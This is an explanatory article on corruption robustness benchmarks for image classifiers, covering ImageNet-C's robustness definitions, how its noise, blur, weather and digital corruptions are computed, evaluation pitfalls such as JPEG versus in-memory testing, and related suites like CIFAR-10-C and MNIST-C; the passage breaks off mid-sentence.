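# Corruption robustness benchmarks for image classifiers: ImageNet-C, its successors, and what they measure

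## What a corruption benchmark tests

A corruption benchmark measures how far an image classifier's accuracy falls when labeled photographs are degraded by algorithm with noise, blur, simulated weather or compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known example, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths, to a standard set of photographs. Many later suites start from this design.

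Such tests matter in practice because a classifier that does very well on images like those it was trained on may also have to process X-rays from a different machine, pictures from a dirty factory camera, or a self-driving car's view of a sandstorm. These examples come from *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* by Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020).

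### One photograph through the test

An image classifier is a function, written f, that takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. In practice f is nearly always a neural network that scores every label and predicts the one with the highest score. For ImageNet-C the list is the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet challenge, a recognition contest that began in 2010.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the challenge's organisers collected candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture contained the target object. The 2012 edition has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each category) and 100,000 test images, each with a single correct label. The organisers rechecked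 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 labelling mistakes. Some categories are very narrow, including 120 breeds of dog.

The organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test images secret, so researchers train on the training set and report results on the validation set, as *Ristretto* (2016), a thesis on shrinking neural networks, describes. In this literature, "validation images" therefore usually means the images used for testing. The usual measure is top-1 error, the percentage of images for which the highest-scoring label is wrong. Top-5 error counts an image as wrong only if the correct label is not among the five highest-scoring labels. Top-1 accuracy is 100 minus the top-1 error, and clean accuracy is accuracy on the uncorrupted images.

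Suppose one of the 50,000 validation images is a photograph of a frog, labelled "tree frog". The evaluator runs the classifier on the clean photograph and notes whether the answer is right. ImageNet-C also supplies 75 damaged copies, one for each corruption at each strength, and the evaluator checks the prediction on each copy against the same label. Hendrycks and Dietterich print a frog of this kind under impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the picture, and describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". The full validation set produces 3.75 million predictions on damaged copies.

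Classifiers are much less accurate on corrupted images. ResNet-50, a network from 2015 that serves as the usual baseline, has a top-1 accuracy of 76.1% on clean photographs. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C is 39.2%, according to Schneider and colleagues.

An average like this hides some changes in both directions. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier's answers on the clean and damaged versions of each image and sorts the results into five outcomes. The classifier may be right both times, go from right to wrong (a harmful flip), go from wrong to right (a correction), give the same wrong answer twice, or swap one wrong answer for another. The drop in accuracy equals the harmful flips minus the corrections, so swaps between wrong answers don't affect it. If noise causes 12 harmful flips and 2 corrections in 100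 images, accuracy falls by 10 points, although 14 answers have changed between right and wrong.

Adding noise to the frog image creates a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and its test data. Standard machine learning assumes that both come from the same source, or distribution. Test data of a kind absent from the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Whether an image is OOD depends on the training set, so a foggy photograph is OOD for a model trained only on clear ones but not for a model trained on many foggy ones.

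### Three definitions of robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average. Let D be the distribution that the clean images and their labels come from, and let C be a set of corruptions, where each corruption c turns an image x into a damaged image c(x). The corruption robustness of f is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big]$$

The innermost condition holds when the classifier predicts the correct label y for a corrupted version of image x. The probability P is the share of images that meet this condition under one corruption, which is the accuracy on that corruption. The expectation E averages these accuracies over all the corruptions in C. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) applies this definition by averaging test accuracy over the corrupted test sets.

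The average needs a weight for each corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition calls for weights that approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. No benchmark achieves this, because nobody knows those frequencies, and they surely differ between a hospital and a motorway. Suppose a classifier gets 60% of foggy images right and 30% of noisy ones. Its robustness is 45% with equal weights, but 57% if fog is nine times as common as noise and the weights reflect that. ImageNet-C gives every corruption type the same weight, which is a reasonable default, but Schneider and colleagues note that its headline score, the mean Corruption Error, reflects only one possible way of averaging.

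Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a worst case. An adversarial example is an image to which someone has added a small distortion, written δ, computed so as to make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich give the usual formulation as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the distortion and b is a small budget that it may not exceed. (Read literally, the formula picks one δ for all images. Attackers more often compute a fresh one for each image.) The noise on the frog, by contrast, is the same sort of noise whatever network is under test, and it may be far larger than an adversary's budget would permit.

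Robustness to common corruptions does not guarantee robustness to adversarial attack, or vice versa. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work proving that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack. Which kind of robustness matters depends on whether there is an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich compare this to speech recognition, where researchers pay more attention to street noise and background chatter than to malicious audio because the chatter is always there.

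Their third definition, perturbation robustness, concerns stability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\,\big]$$

Here ε is a slight change drawn from a set that doesn't depend on the classifier. The evaluator compares the prediction on the altered image with the prediction on the original, not with the correct label, so a network that wrongly labels the frog "bullfrog" both before and after the change counts as stable. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that consistency can be measured without correct labels, which are often unavailable once a system is in use.

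Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion dataset for this purpose, ImageNet-P, out of short sequences in which a photograph changes a little from frame to frame. In one type the picture slides sideways by a pixel at a time. The results were poor. When the change was a gradual rescaling, the small network ResNet-18 had a 15.6% chance of giving a different top answer from one frame to the next. Nor does stability simply follow from doing well on corruptions. ResNet-18 beats the older VGG-19 on ImageNet-C, with an error score of 84.7 against 88.9, yet its predictions flip more often on ImageNet-P, with a score of 72.8 against 66.9. (On both scales lower is better and AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 100.)

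Newer models are still unstable under small edits. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that output an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use as a description of the image. They found the models generally non-robust to nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, and the shifts in the embeddings could also lower classification accuracy.

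### Why the labels carry over

Corruption benchmarks test classifiers under covariate shift, a kind of distribution shift. The joint probability of an image x and a label y is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is how common the image is and p(y | x) is how probable the label is given the image. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes between training and testing while p(y | x) stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons, which look quite different even though the definition of a cat hasn't changed. Schneider and colleagues apply the same definition of covariate shift to ImageNet-C, whose designers introduced the shift on purpose.

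Adding fog to a labelled photograph with an algorithm saves a lot of human work, because a foggy version of a "tree frog" image keeps that label. Labelling ImageNet took many human votes. For every category, at least ten workers judged each image in an initial sample, just to establish how many votes the remaining images would need. Using the same photograph with and without fog also lets the evaluator attribute a changed prediction to the fog algorithm. A collection of real foggy photographs would need new labels and would differ from the original collection in many other respects.

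A corruption benchmark depends on the corruptions leaving each image's correct label unchanged. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) states this as a formal assumption, because if a corruption could change the true label while the test kept the old one, any classifier would be bound to make some errors. A low score could then come from either a poor classifier or images that no classifier could get right.

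Covariate shift is an idealisation here. It seems a safe assumption for most of the 75 conditions, such as light fog or mild noise, but is doubtful for the most severe. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the target object and makes classification impractical. The object is still in the scene, but the image may no longer contain enough evidence to identify it. Several labels then fit the same image, so p(y | x) is no longer sharp, and the highest achievable accuracy may be below 100%.

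### A fixed public set, and rules for using it

Before ImageNet-C, researchers chose their own corruptions when testing networks on damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe how Hosseini and colleagues made Google's Cloud Vision service fail with impulse noise, Dodge and Karam compared networks with people on Gaussian noise and blur, and Geirhos and colleagues used noise and elastic deformation. Such results are hard to compare. Test conditions can also change between publications, and a team can report only the corruptions on which its method does well. Hendrycks and Dietterich call these problems "moving goal posts and result cherry picking", and they introduced ImageNet-C as a common dataset to address them.

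A noise-removal filter tested only on noisy images can look like an improvement even if it makes a classifier worse across other corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a standard filter to the ImageNet-C images before passing them to ResNet-50, and its overall error score rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They attribute the increase to the filter also smoothing fine detail out of images that had no noise, so that losses on the other corruptions outweighed the gains on noise.

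Hendrycks (2018), in the code repository *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, strongly prefers that evaluators download the saved image files instead of generating the corruptions themselves, because random noise differs on every run and the saved files let everyone test on identical images. The repository also has a public leaderboard, limited to ResNet-50 models trained on the standard ImageNet training set, and includes a reminder to check each method's results on all 15 corruptions, since some methods improve results on a few and worsen them on others.

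The other aim was to test whether classifiers can handle corruptions they were not trained on, as people can. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention new Instagram filters as an everyday example of unfamiliar distortions that people cope with. This test only works if the benchmark's corruptions are kept out of training. A network trained on the 15 test corruptions may score well and still fail on a sixteenth. Vasiljevic and colleagues had already found that further training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types.

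Under the ImageNet-C protocol, researchers train on the ImageNet training set and any other training sets they like. They may use standard data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as crops and mirror images. They may also train with other distortions, such as uniform noise. They are discouraged from training on the test corruptions themselves, and should say so if they do. For tuning a method before the final test, they can use four extra corruptions, one from each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate (more or less vivid colour). The standard evaluation treats each image separately, so a model may not use a batch of foggy images to adapt to fog.

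The rule on training was stricter in the first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), which said that the network should not train on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version relies on disclosure instead, and both versions leave much to the investigator's judgement. The 2019 version permits uniform noise and discourages Gaussian noise, though the two look much alike. Investigators may also add any training set, which leaves even more room for judgement, since a large enough collection of web photographs will include blurred, foggy and badly compressed images.

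Hendrycks and Dietterich expected that progress on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains" because its corruptions are diverse and numerous. Whether they are right depends partly on how plausible the simulated damage is, how sensible the five severity levels and the scoring formula are, and whether the 15 corruption types amount to 15 separate tests. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) accepts that such suites are effective stress tests, but objects that their designers group corruptions by design convenience rather than by how degradation arises when a camera forms an image.

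Even on a well-made benchmark, a method could raise its score without helping on corruptions outside the 15 or on natural images, which no algorithm has altered and which differ from the training photographs in ways nobody designed. Wei and colleagues, summarising earlier work, write that robustness to synthetic changes need not transfer uniformly to natural shifts or to corruptions that look different.

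## How the ImageNet-C images are made

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital. Each corruption is a short function that takes a photograph and a severity from 1 to 5 and returns a damaged copy. The photograph is a grid of pixels, normally 224 by 224, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue intensity. Most of the functions rescale these numbers to lie between 0 (none) and 1 (full), alter them, and clip the result, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

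The constants in this section come from YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of the original code. That copy uses a rewritten version of motion blur, which the snow function also uses, so at least these two corruptions differ from the official version.

### Noise

Gaussian noise can appear in photographs taken in low light. To imitate it, the function draws a random number ε for every colour value x from a bell curve centred on zero, and adds the two:

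$$x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+\varepsilon,\,0,\,1),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The standard deviation σ sets the typical size of the Gaussian noise and rises from 0.08 to 0.38 over the five severities. If noise of 0.2 is added to a pixel value of 0.9, the sum of 1.1 is clipped to 1. Clipping makes the noise lopsided in very dark and very bright areas. A black pixel can only get lighter, and at σ = 0.38 black areas rise to an average of about 0.15, so heavy Gaussian noise lowers the picture's contrast as well as making it grainy.

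Shot noise comes from light itself. Light arrives in discrete packets, so even an evenly lit wall produces slightly uneven counts on a camera sensor. The function treats each colour value as an expected count, draws an actual count from a Poisson distribution (the standard model for independent random arrivals), and converts the count back into a colour value:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x)}{c},\,0,\,1\right)$$

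Here c is the expected count at full intensity, and a lower c means more noise. Before clipping, the standard deviation is √(x/c), so shot noise, unlike Gaussian noise, depends on brightness. With c = 12, the standard deviation is about 0.29 for a value of 1. For a value of 0.1 it is about 0.09, which is nearly as large as the value itself. At severity 5, c is 3, so every colour value in the output is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

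Impulse noise imitates bit errors, faults that change a stored or transmitted value. The function picks colour values at random and sets each to 0 or 1. Because it treats red, green and blue separately, the specks are coloured, unlike the black and white specks of ordinary salt-and-pepper noise. At severity 5 it replaces 27% of the values, which leaves about 39% of pixels with all three colours intact.

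### Blur

A lens that is out of focus spreads each point of light into a small disk. The defocus function reproduces this by convolution, meaning that it replaces each colour value with a weighted average of the values around it:

$$x'(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}K(u,v)\,x(i+u,\,j+v)$$

The weights K are equal inside a disk of radius r and zero outside it, and they add up to 1. The code also softens the rim of the disk slightly. Each average covers 29 pixels at the mildest setting, a radius of 3 pixels, and 317 at the harshest, a radius of 10.

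Glass blur imitates the view through a frosted window. The function blurs the image slightly, swaps each pixel in turn with a randomly chosen nearby pixel, and then blurs the image again. Even at severity 5, the chosen pixel is at most four pixels away, so the overall layout survives while edges and textures become ragged.

Motion blur averages pixels along a line, as happens when a camera moves quickly during an exposure. The function picks the line's angle at random for each image. The original code relies on an external image library for this step, which makes it awkward to install, and developers have written replacements. CERN's *imagecorruptions 1.1.2*, a hosted copy of a package that extends the corruptions to images of any size, documents one. YAMLE has another, which differs from the original. Its code fills in a vertical column of weights for a kernel labelled horizontal, so the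 streaks run closer to vertical. The snow function uses the same blur with the angle turned by 90 degrees, so YAMLE's snowflakes streak sideways.

Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. The function enlarges the photograph about its centre by gradually increasing amounts, up to roughly 10% at the mildest setting and 30% at the harshest, and averages the enlarged copies with the original. The centre stays fairly sharp while the edges smear outwards.

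All four functions ignore how far objects are from the camera. In a real scene, near and far objects blur by different amounts, and *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) argues that motion blur that is uniform regardless of distance is unlikely to occur in the real world.

### Weather

Snow is the most elaborate of the 15 functions. It fills a grid with random numbers, enlarges the grid so that single points become clumps, and deletes everything below a threshold, which leaves scattered flakes. It then applies motion blur to turn the flakes into streaks. Finally, it whitens the photograph somewhat and adds the layer of streaks along with a copy rotated by 180 degrees, so each streak appears on opposite sides of the picture.

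Frost imitates ice crystals on a lens or window, and it is the only corruption that uses real photographs of the condition. The function crops a random piece F from a photograph of frost and blends it with the image:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}(a\,x+b\,F)$$

At severity 3, the weights a and b are both 0.7. They add up to more than 1 at every severity, so frost brightens an image as well as covering it. YAMLE's code lists six frost photographs but picks randomly from only the first five.

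Fog needs a cloud that is patchy at every scale, and the function makes one with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for generating random terrain. The algorithm starts with a coarse grid of points. It gives the centre of each square the average of the four corners plus a random offset. It then fills in the points midway along the edges in the same way, from the four nearest points around each. After that it halves the grid spacing, shrinks the random offsets, and repeats until every pixel has a value. The result, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is a fog map m, different for each image. The function adds the map to the photograph with strength a and then compresses the sum back into the original range:

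$$x'=(x+a\,m)\cdot\frac{M}{M+a}$$

M is the largest colour value in the photograph, usually close to 1. With M = 1 and a = 2.5, the function divides everything by 3.5, so the simulated fog also reduces contrast. Two pixels that differed by 0.35 now differ by 0.1, apart from any difference the fog map adds.

The formula has no term for distance. Real fog hides a distant hillside more than a nearby fence, because light from the hillside passes through more fog. The fog map is random, so it may well cover the fence and leave the hillside clear.

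The brightness corruption simulates changes in daylight. It converts each pixel to HSV, a colour system in which one number is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue intensities, and adds a constant of 0.1 to 0.5 to that number. The constant is always positive, so the corruption simulates only increases in daylight. ImageNet-C has no test of plain underexposure, since Gaussian noise, which stands in for low light, doesn't darken the picture either.

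### Digital

Contrast depends on lighting conditions and on the colour of the object. The function computes the mean μ of each colour over the whole image and shrinks every deviation from it:

$$x'=\mu+c\,(x-\mu)$$

The contrast corruption multiplies each pixel value's distance from the image mean, μ, by a factor c. If μ is 0.5 and c is 0.2, a value of 0.9 becomes 0.58. The factor falls from 0.4 at severity 1 to 0.05 at severity 5. Because c never exceeds 1, the benchmark covers washed-out images but not high-contrast ones, although Hendrycks and Dietterich note that contrast can be high or low in practice. Images also lose precision at c = 0.05, because an ordinary image file stores each colour channel in 256 levels and this setting compresses the full range into about 13.

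An elastic transform stretches or contracts small regions of the image. The function first skews the whole image slightly, then draws a random shift for every pixel, smooths the shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together, and takes each pixel's colour from its shifted position. Hendrycks and Dietterich name no everyday cause for this corruption, and it is harder to connect to a real camera than the others.

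Pixelation occurs when someone enlarges a low-resolution image. The pixelation function shrinks the photograph and scales it back up, which produces visible blocks. At severity 5, the shrunken image is 56 by 56 pixels.

The last corruption, JPEG, saves the image as a low-quality JPEG file and reopens it. JPEG encoding converts the colours, rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns (the discrete cosine transform), rounds the strengths of those patterns, and packs the rounded numbers into a small file (*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, 2021). Most of the loss comes from the rounding, which is coarser at lower quality settings and produces visible blocks and halos.

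### The four extra corruptions

The four extra corruptions for tuning a method work as follows.

- Speckle noise adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the brightness of each pixel, x′ = x + xε.
- Gaussian blur is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in which closer pixels count for more.
- Spatter smooths and thresholds a random pattern to make droplets on the lens. The droplets are pale water at the three lower severities and brown mud at the two higher ones.
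- Saturate works in both directions, draining colour at severities 1 and 2 and intensifying it from 3 to 5.

*Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) uses the four validation corruptions as intended, to choose the best training settings before the final test. Other sources group them with the 15 test corruptions. *SwordBench* describes ImageNet-C as a suite of 19 corruptions, and *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a PyPI package for applying the corruptions to new images, lists all 19 together.

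Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, object that the four extra corruptions resemble the test corruptions too closely to serve as held-out data. A validation set should normally resemble the test set, but this test is meant to be unfamiliar. They compare the alterations used in training to a training set and the corruptions to a test set, and argue that a fair test needs corruptions of a different kind from those that guided the tuning. They built such a suite, ImageNet-C-bar.

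The formulas show that at least two of the four validation corruptions closely resemble test corruptions. Speckle noise grows in proportion to brightness and shot noise in proportion to its square root, but both look like grain. Gaussian blur and defocus blur differ only in the shape of the averaging window. Tuning a method on speckle noise and Gaussian blur is therefore very close to tuning it on the test. The overlap is less of a concern for saturate, which has no obvious counterpart among the 15 test corruptions.

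Avoiding the four extra corruptions doesn't necessarily prevent overfitting to the benchmark. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent it by choosing their settings based on accuracy under several strengths of Gaussian noise, but Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions.

### JPEG files and in-memory copies

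Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the official ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs. They note that an image with Gaussian noise therefore also has slight JPEG damage. The same is true of every other corruption, and an image in the JPEG category has been compressed at least twice.

Many researchers run the corruption functions in memory instead of using the files. Nine of the 15 functions involve random draws, so the images then vary from run to run. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, offers a regenerated ImageNet-C with the random draws fixed. Version 3.1.0 corrected the order of cropping and resizing and the file encoding, according to its notes, so scores from the earlier version may not be comparable with newer ones.

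In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) measured how much the choice affects accuracy. They tested two Inception-v3 networks, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, on both the official files and corruptions generated in memory. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

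| Corruption | Ordinary network, in memory | Ordinary network, JPEG files | Noise-trained network, in memory | Noise-trained network, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | 66.4 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.0 | 33.1 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 52.3 |
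| Contrast | 45.2 | 35.9 | 39.0 | 35.8 |

Training on noise raises accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points when the test images are corrupted in memory and never compressed, but by less than 4 points on the official files, which are JPEGs. At severity 5, the noise-trained network classifies 57% of the uncompressed images correctly and 10% of the JPEGs, although people can hardly see the difference between them. A likely reason is that compression changes the structure of the noise. Without compression, the test noise is the same kind used in training, with every pixel independent of its neighbours. JPEG rounds wave patterns that span many pixels, so the noise is no longer independent from pixel to pixel.

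Saving the corrupted images to files also changes what a researcher would conclude about the side effects of noise training. Noise training lowers accuracy on fog by 6 points when the images are corrupted in memory, but not when they are read from the saved files.

Ford and colleagues attribute the differences to compression artefacts. That explanation is convincing for noise but seems weak for the table's 9-point loss on defocus blur, where light compression has little fine detail left to damage. Image size may also be a factor. Inception-v3 normally takes images larger than the standard 224 by 224, and a blur with a fixed radius in pixels does less damage to a larger image. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply an Inception-sized edition, so a size mismatch is only a possibility.

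Results from Lopes and colleagues support the explanation for noise. Their method, Patch Gaussian, trains a network on images that contain a square patch of Gaussian noise. They report scores on the official files and on 12 of the corruptions without the extra compression. On the three noise corruptions, a ResNet-50 trained this way has about 12% less error than their baseline on the official files, and their averages imply a reduction of about 42% on the uncompressed images. On the remaining corruptions, the reduction is 3 to 4% with or without the extra compression. Testing in memory therefore makes noise-based training methods look much better on noise than testing on the official files does.

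Some researchers treat the two versions as distinct. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), for example, counts in-memory fog and on-disk fog as separate corruptions, for a total of 38 types. Mintun and colleagues generate everything in memory and warn that this choice can affect results, especially for corruptions that change fine detail.

### Two scores for one baseline

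The usual ResNet-50 baseline has a mean Corruption Error (mCE) of 76.7, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports 80.6 for a standard ResNet-50 with the same clean error of 23.9%. This 3.9-point difference is as large as the gain that some published methods claim. *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the official repository's documentation, includes a warning about the difference in connection with Patch Uniform, a method related to Patch Gaussian. Patch Uniform has an mCE of 74.3, which is 2.4 points better than the first baseline and 6.3 points better than the second.

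The AugMix baseline is higher, but the difference between files and in-memory images should make it lower. Ford and colleagues found that in-memory corruptions are mostly easier, so skipping the JPEG files should lower a network's score, at least if the AlexNet errors in the formula stay the same.

The errors on individual corruptions are a better clue. Compared with the 2019 figures, the AugMix baseline's errors are 1 to 2 points lower on the three kinds of noise, identical on zoom blur and pixelation, and 6 to 9 points higher on defocus blur, motion blur, elastic transform, contrast and all four weather corruptions. This looks a little like the difference between the table's columns for the ordinary network, where errors also rise most on defocus blur, fog and contrast and hardly change on zoom blur. Perhaps the images went through an extra step before reaching the network, such as another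 crop or resize. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* describes how different decoding and resizing software can turn one image file into different pixel values.

AugMix also scores worse in the paper (68.4) than on the repository's leaderboard (65.3), with nearly the same clean error. The method and the baseline are both 3 to 4 points worse in the paper, which suggests a shared cause in the software rather than an unlucky training run.

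Differences in training could also produce a gap this large. Lopes and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50, which had a clean error of 23.6% and scored 75.3 on the official files. On fog, their baseline has a Corruption Error of 59, while the AugMix baseline has 75. Details of training can evidently make networks with almost the same accuracy on clean photographs differ a lot on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain their figure, and the published numbers don't show which explanation is right. The safest comparison is between a method and a baseline that the same team trained and tested with the same code.

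### Smaller editions and MNIST-C

Testing a network on all of ImageNet-C takes 3.75 million predictions, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also made versions with smaller images for quick experiments. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of 32-by-32-pixel photographs with 10 and 100 categories. Each has 10,000 test images, so a full test takes 750,000 predictions. Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 of the ImageNet categories at 64 by 64 pixels.

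CIFAR-10-C applies the corruptions directly to the small CIFAR images, with different constants, rather than shrinking the images in ImageNet-C. For instance, its Gaussian noise has a σ of 0.04 to 0.10, at most half the value used for full-sized photographs at each severity, and its frost function first reduces the photographs of ice to a fifth of their size. A given severity in CIFAR-10-C therefore isn't the same physical amount of damage as in ImageNet-C.

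The CIFAR-10-C files are also stored differently. Ford and colleagues note that they are plain arrays of numbers, saved without added compression. In their tests, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C shot noise from 59.3% to 91.8%, a gain of over 32 points, compared with less than 5 on the ImageNet-C JPEGs. Differences between the networks and datasets may explain some of this gap, but a researcher who develops a noise-based method on CIFAR-10-C can expect to lose a good part of the gain on the official ImageNet-C.

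MNIST, a collection of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, needed a different selection of corruptions. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, started with 31 candidates from earlier work on robustness and image processing. They set each candidate to a strength that lowered networks' accuracy but left the digit readable, judging readability by eye. They then trained networks on many combinations of the 31 and compared the results to avoid picking groups of corruptions on which networks performed very similarly. They chose the final 15 by four criteria: each corruption should cause errors, preserve the meaning of the image and be realistic, and the set as a whole should be broad.

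Seven of the 15 corruptions are modified from ImageNet-C: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, brightness, fog and spatter. Four are geometric changes to the digit: shearing, scaling, rotating and shifting. The others are an inverted stripe, a dotted line, a zigzag, and Canny edges, which replaces the digit with its outline. Mu and Gilmer class Canny edges as a physical modification of the image, but its realism is debatable because it is hard to think of a scanner or pen that would produce it.

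A simple network that classifies 99.2% of clean digits correctly has an average accuracy of 90.7% on the 15 corruptions. (The published mean of 91.2% counts the clean images as a sixteenth condition.) Shifting and Canny edges account for over half of its errors, with accuracies of 56.3% and 67.2%, but it scores 98.3% on shot noise. Three networks trained to resist adversarial attacks did worse on average than the simple network, and one of them fell to 10.4% on brightened digits, about the level of random guessing.

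Mu and Gilmer also checked whether training on some corruptions helps with others. They trained the simple network further on 30 of the 31 candidates, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each candidate. Average accuracy on the left-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, whereas training on all 31 raised the average to 98.0%. Accuracy on some left-out corruptions changed much more. It rose from 56.3% to 87.4% on shifted digits, presumably because the network learned something similar from other geometric changes, but fell from 91.5% to 75.4% on striped digits.

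## How severity is set

ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five severity levels, and its designers chose the settings for each level by hand. At severity 3, for example, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.18. Hendrycks and Dietterich included several levels because real corruptions vary in intensity. The code has no formula for generating the settings and no common unit for comparing them across corruptions.

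The table shows three of the lists in YAMLE's copy of the code, each with its counterpart for 32-pixel images. For JPEG quality and contrast, a lower number means more damage.

| Setting | Image width | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 224 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 32 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
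| JPEG quality | 224 | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| JPEG quality | 32 | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |
| Contrast factor | 224 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Contrast factor | 32 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The spacing between severity levels differs by corruption and image size. On full-sized images, the noise grows by a factor of about 1.5 at each level, while the contrast factor drops by 0.1 three times and then halves. On small images, the noise hardly grows over the last three levels.

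The settings for small images are also much weaker. Their lowest JPEG quality is 40, while the highest for full-sized images is 25, and their contrast factor at severity 3 equals the full-sized factor at severity 1. Small images probably need weaker corruption because they have less detail to lose. A 32×32 image has about a fiftieth as many pixels as a 224×224 one.

### Corruptions with several settings

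Some functions take several settings, which don't all move in the same direction as severity rises. Elastic transform has three: the size of the random shifts, how much the function smooths them, and a limit on the skew applied before them. At severity 2, the skew can move the function's reference points by up to 20% of the image width in each direction, or about 45 pixels. From severity 3 upwards, the limit is 2%, or less than 5 pixels. The smoothed shifts are roughly 4 pixels at severity 2, under 1 pixel at severity 3 and 2 pixels at severity 5. Elastic transform is therefore practically two different corruptions, one at severities 1 and 2 that mostly tilts and stretches the whole picture, and another at severities 3 to 5 that keeps the picture's overall shape and makes the edges ripple.

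Snow has seven settings, and not all of them increase with severity. The factor that enlarges random points into flakes is 3, 2, 4, 4.5 and 2.5 at severities 1 to 5, so the flakes are smaller at severity 5 than at severity 4. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a smaller factor also fits more flakes into the picture, and the function whitens the photograph more at severity 5. Glass blur spreads pixels further as severity rises, but the number of shuffling passes is 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2. Fog has a strength of 2.5 at both severities 3 and 4, and only the texture of the cloud changes between them.

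With so many settings moving in different directions, the lists alone don't show whether the combined damage increases.

### Measuring the damage

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* measures the 15 corruptions and the four extra ones on 5,000 photographs from COCO, an object detection dataset. The taxonomy classifies each degradation by its visible effect and its main cause: the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing and compression, or faults in transmission and the wider system.

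Similar-looking damage can depend on different factors. Defocus depends on aperture and distance, motion blur on movement and shutter time, and over-smoothing on the camera's software, so there is no natural reason for severity level 3 of one to match level 3 of another. The proposal keeps each benchmark's existing levels and adds a measured strength to each level.

One of its measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the mean squared difference between the clean and damaged pixels (MSE) on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

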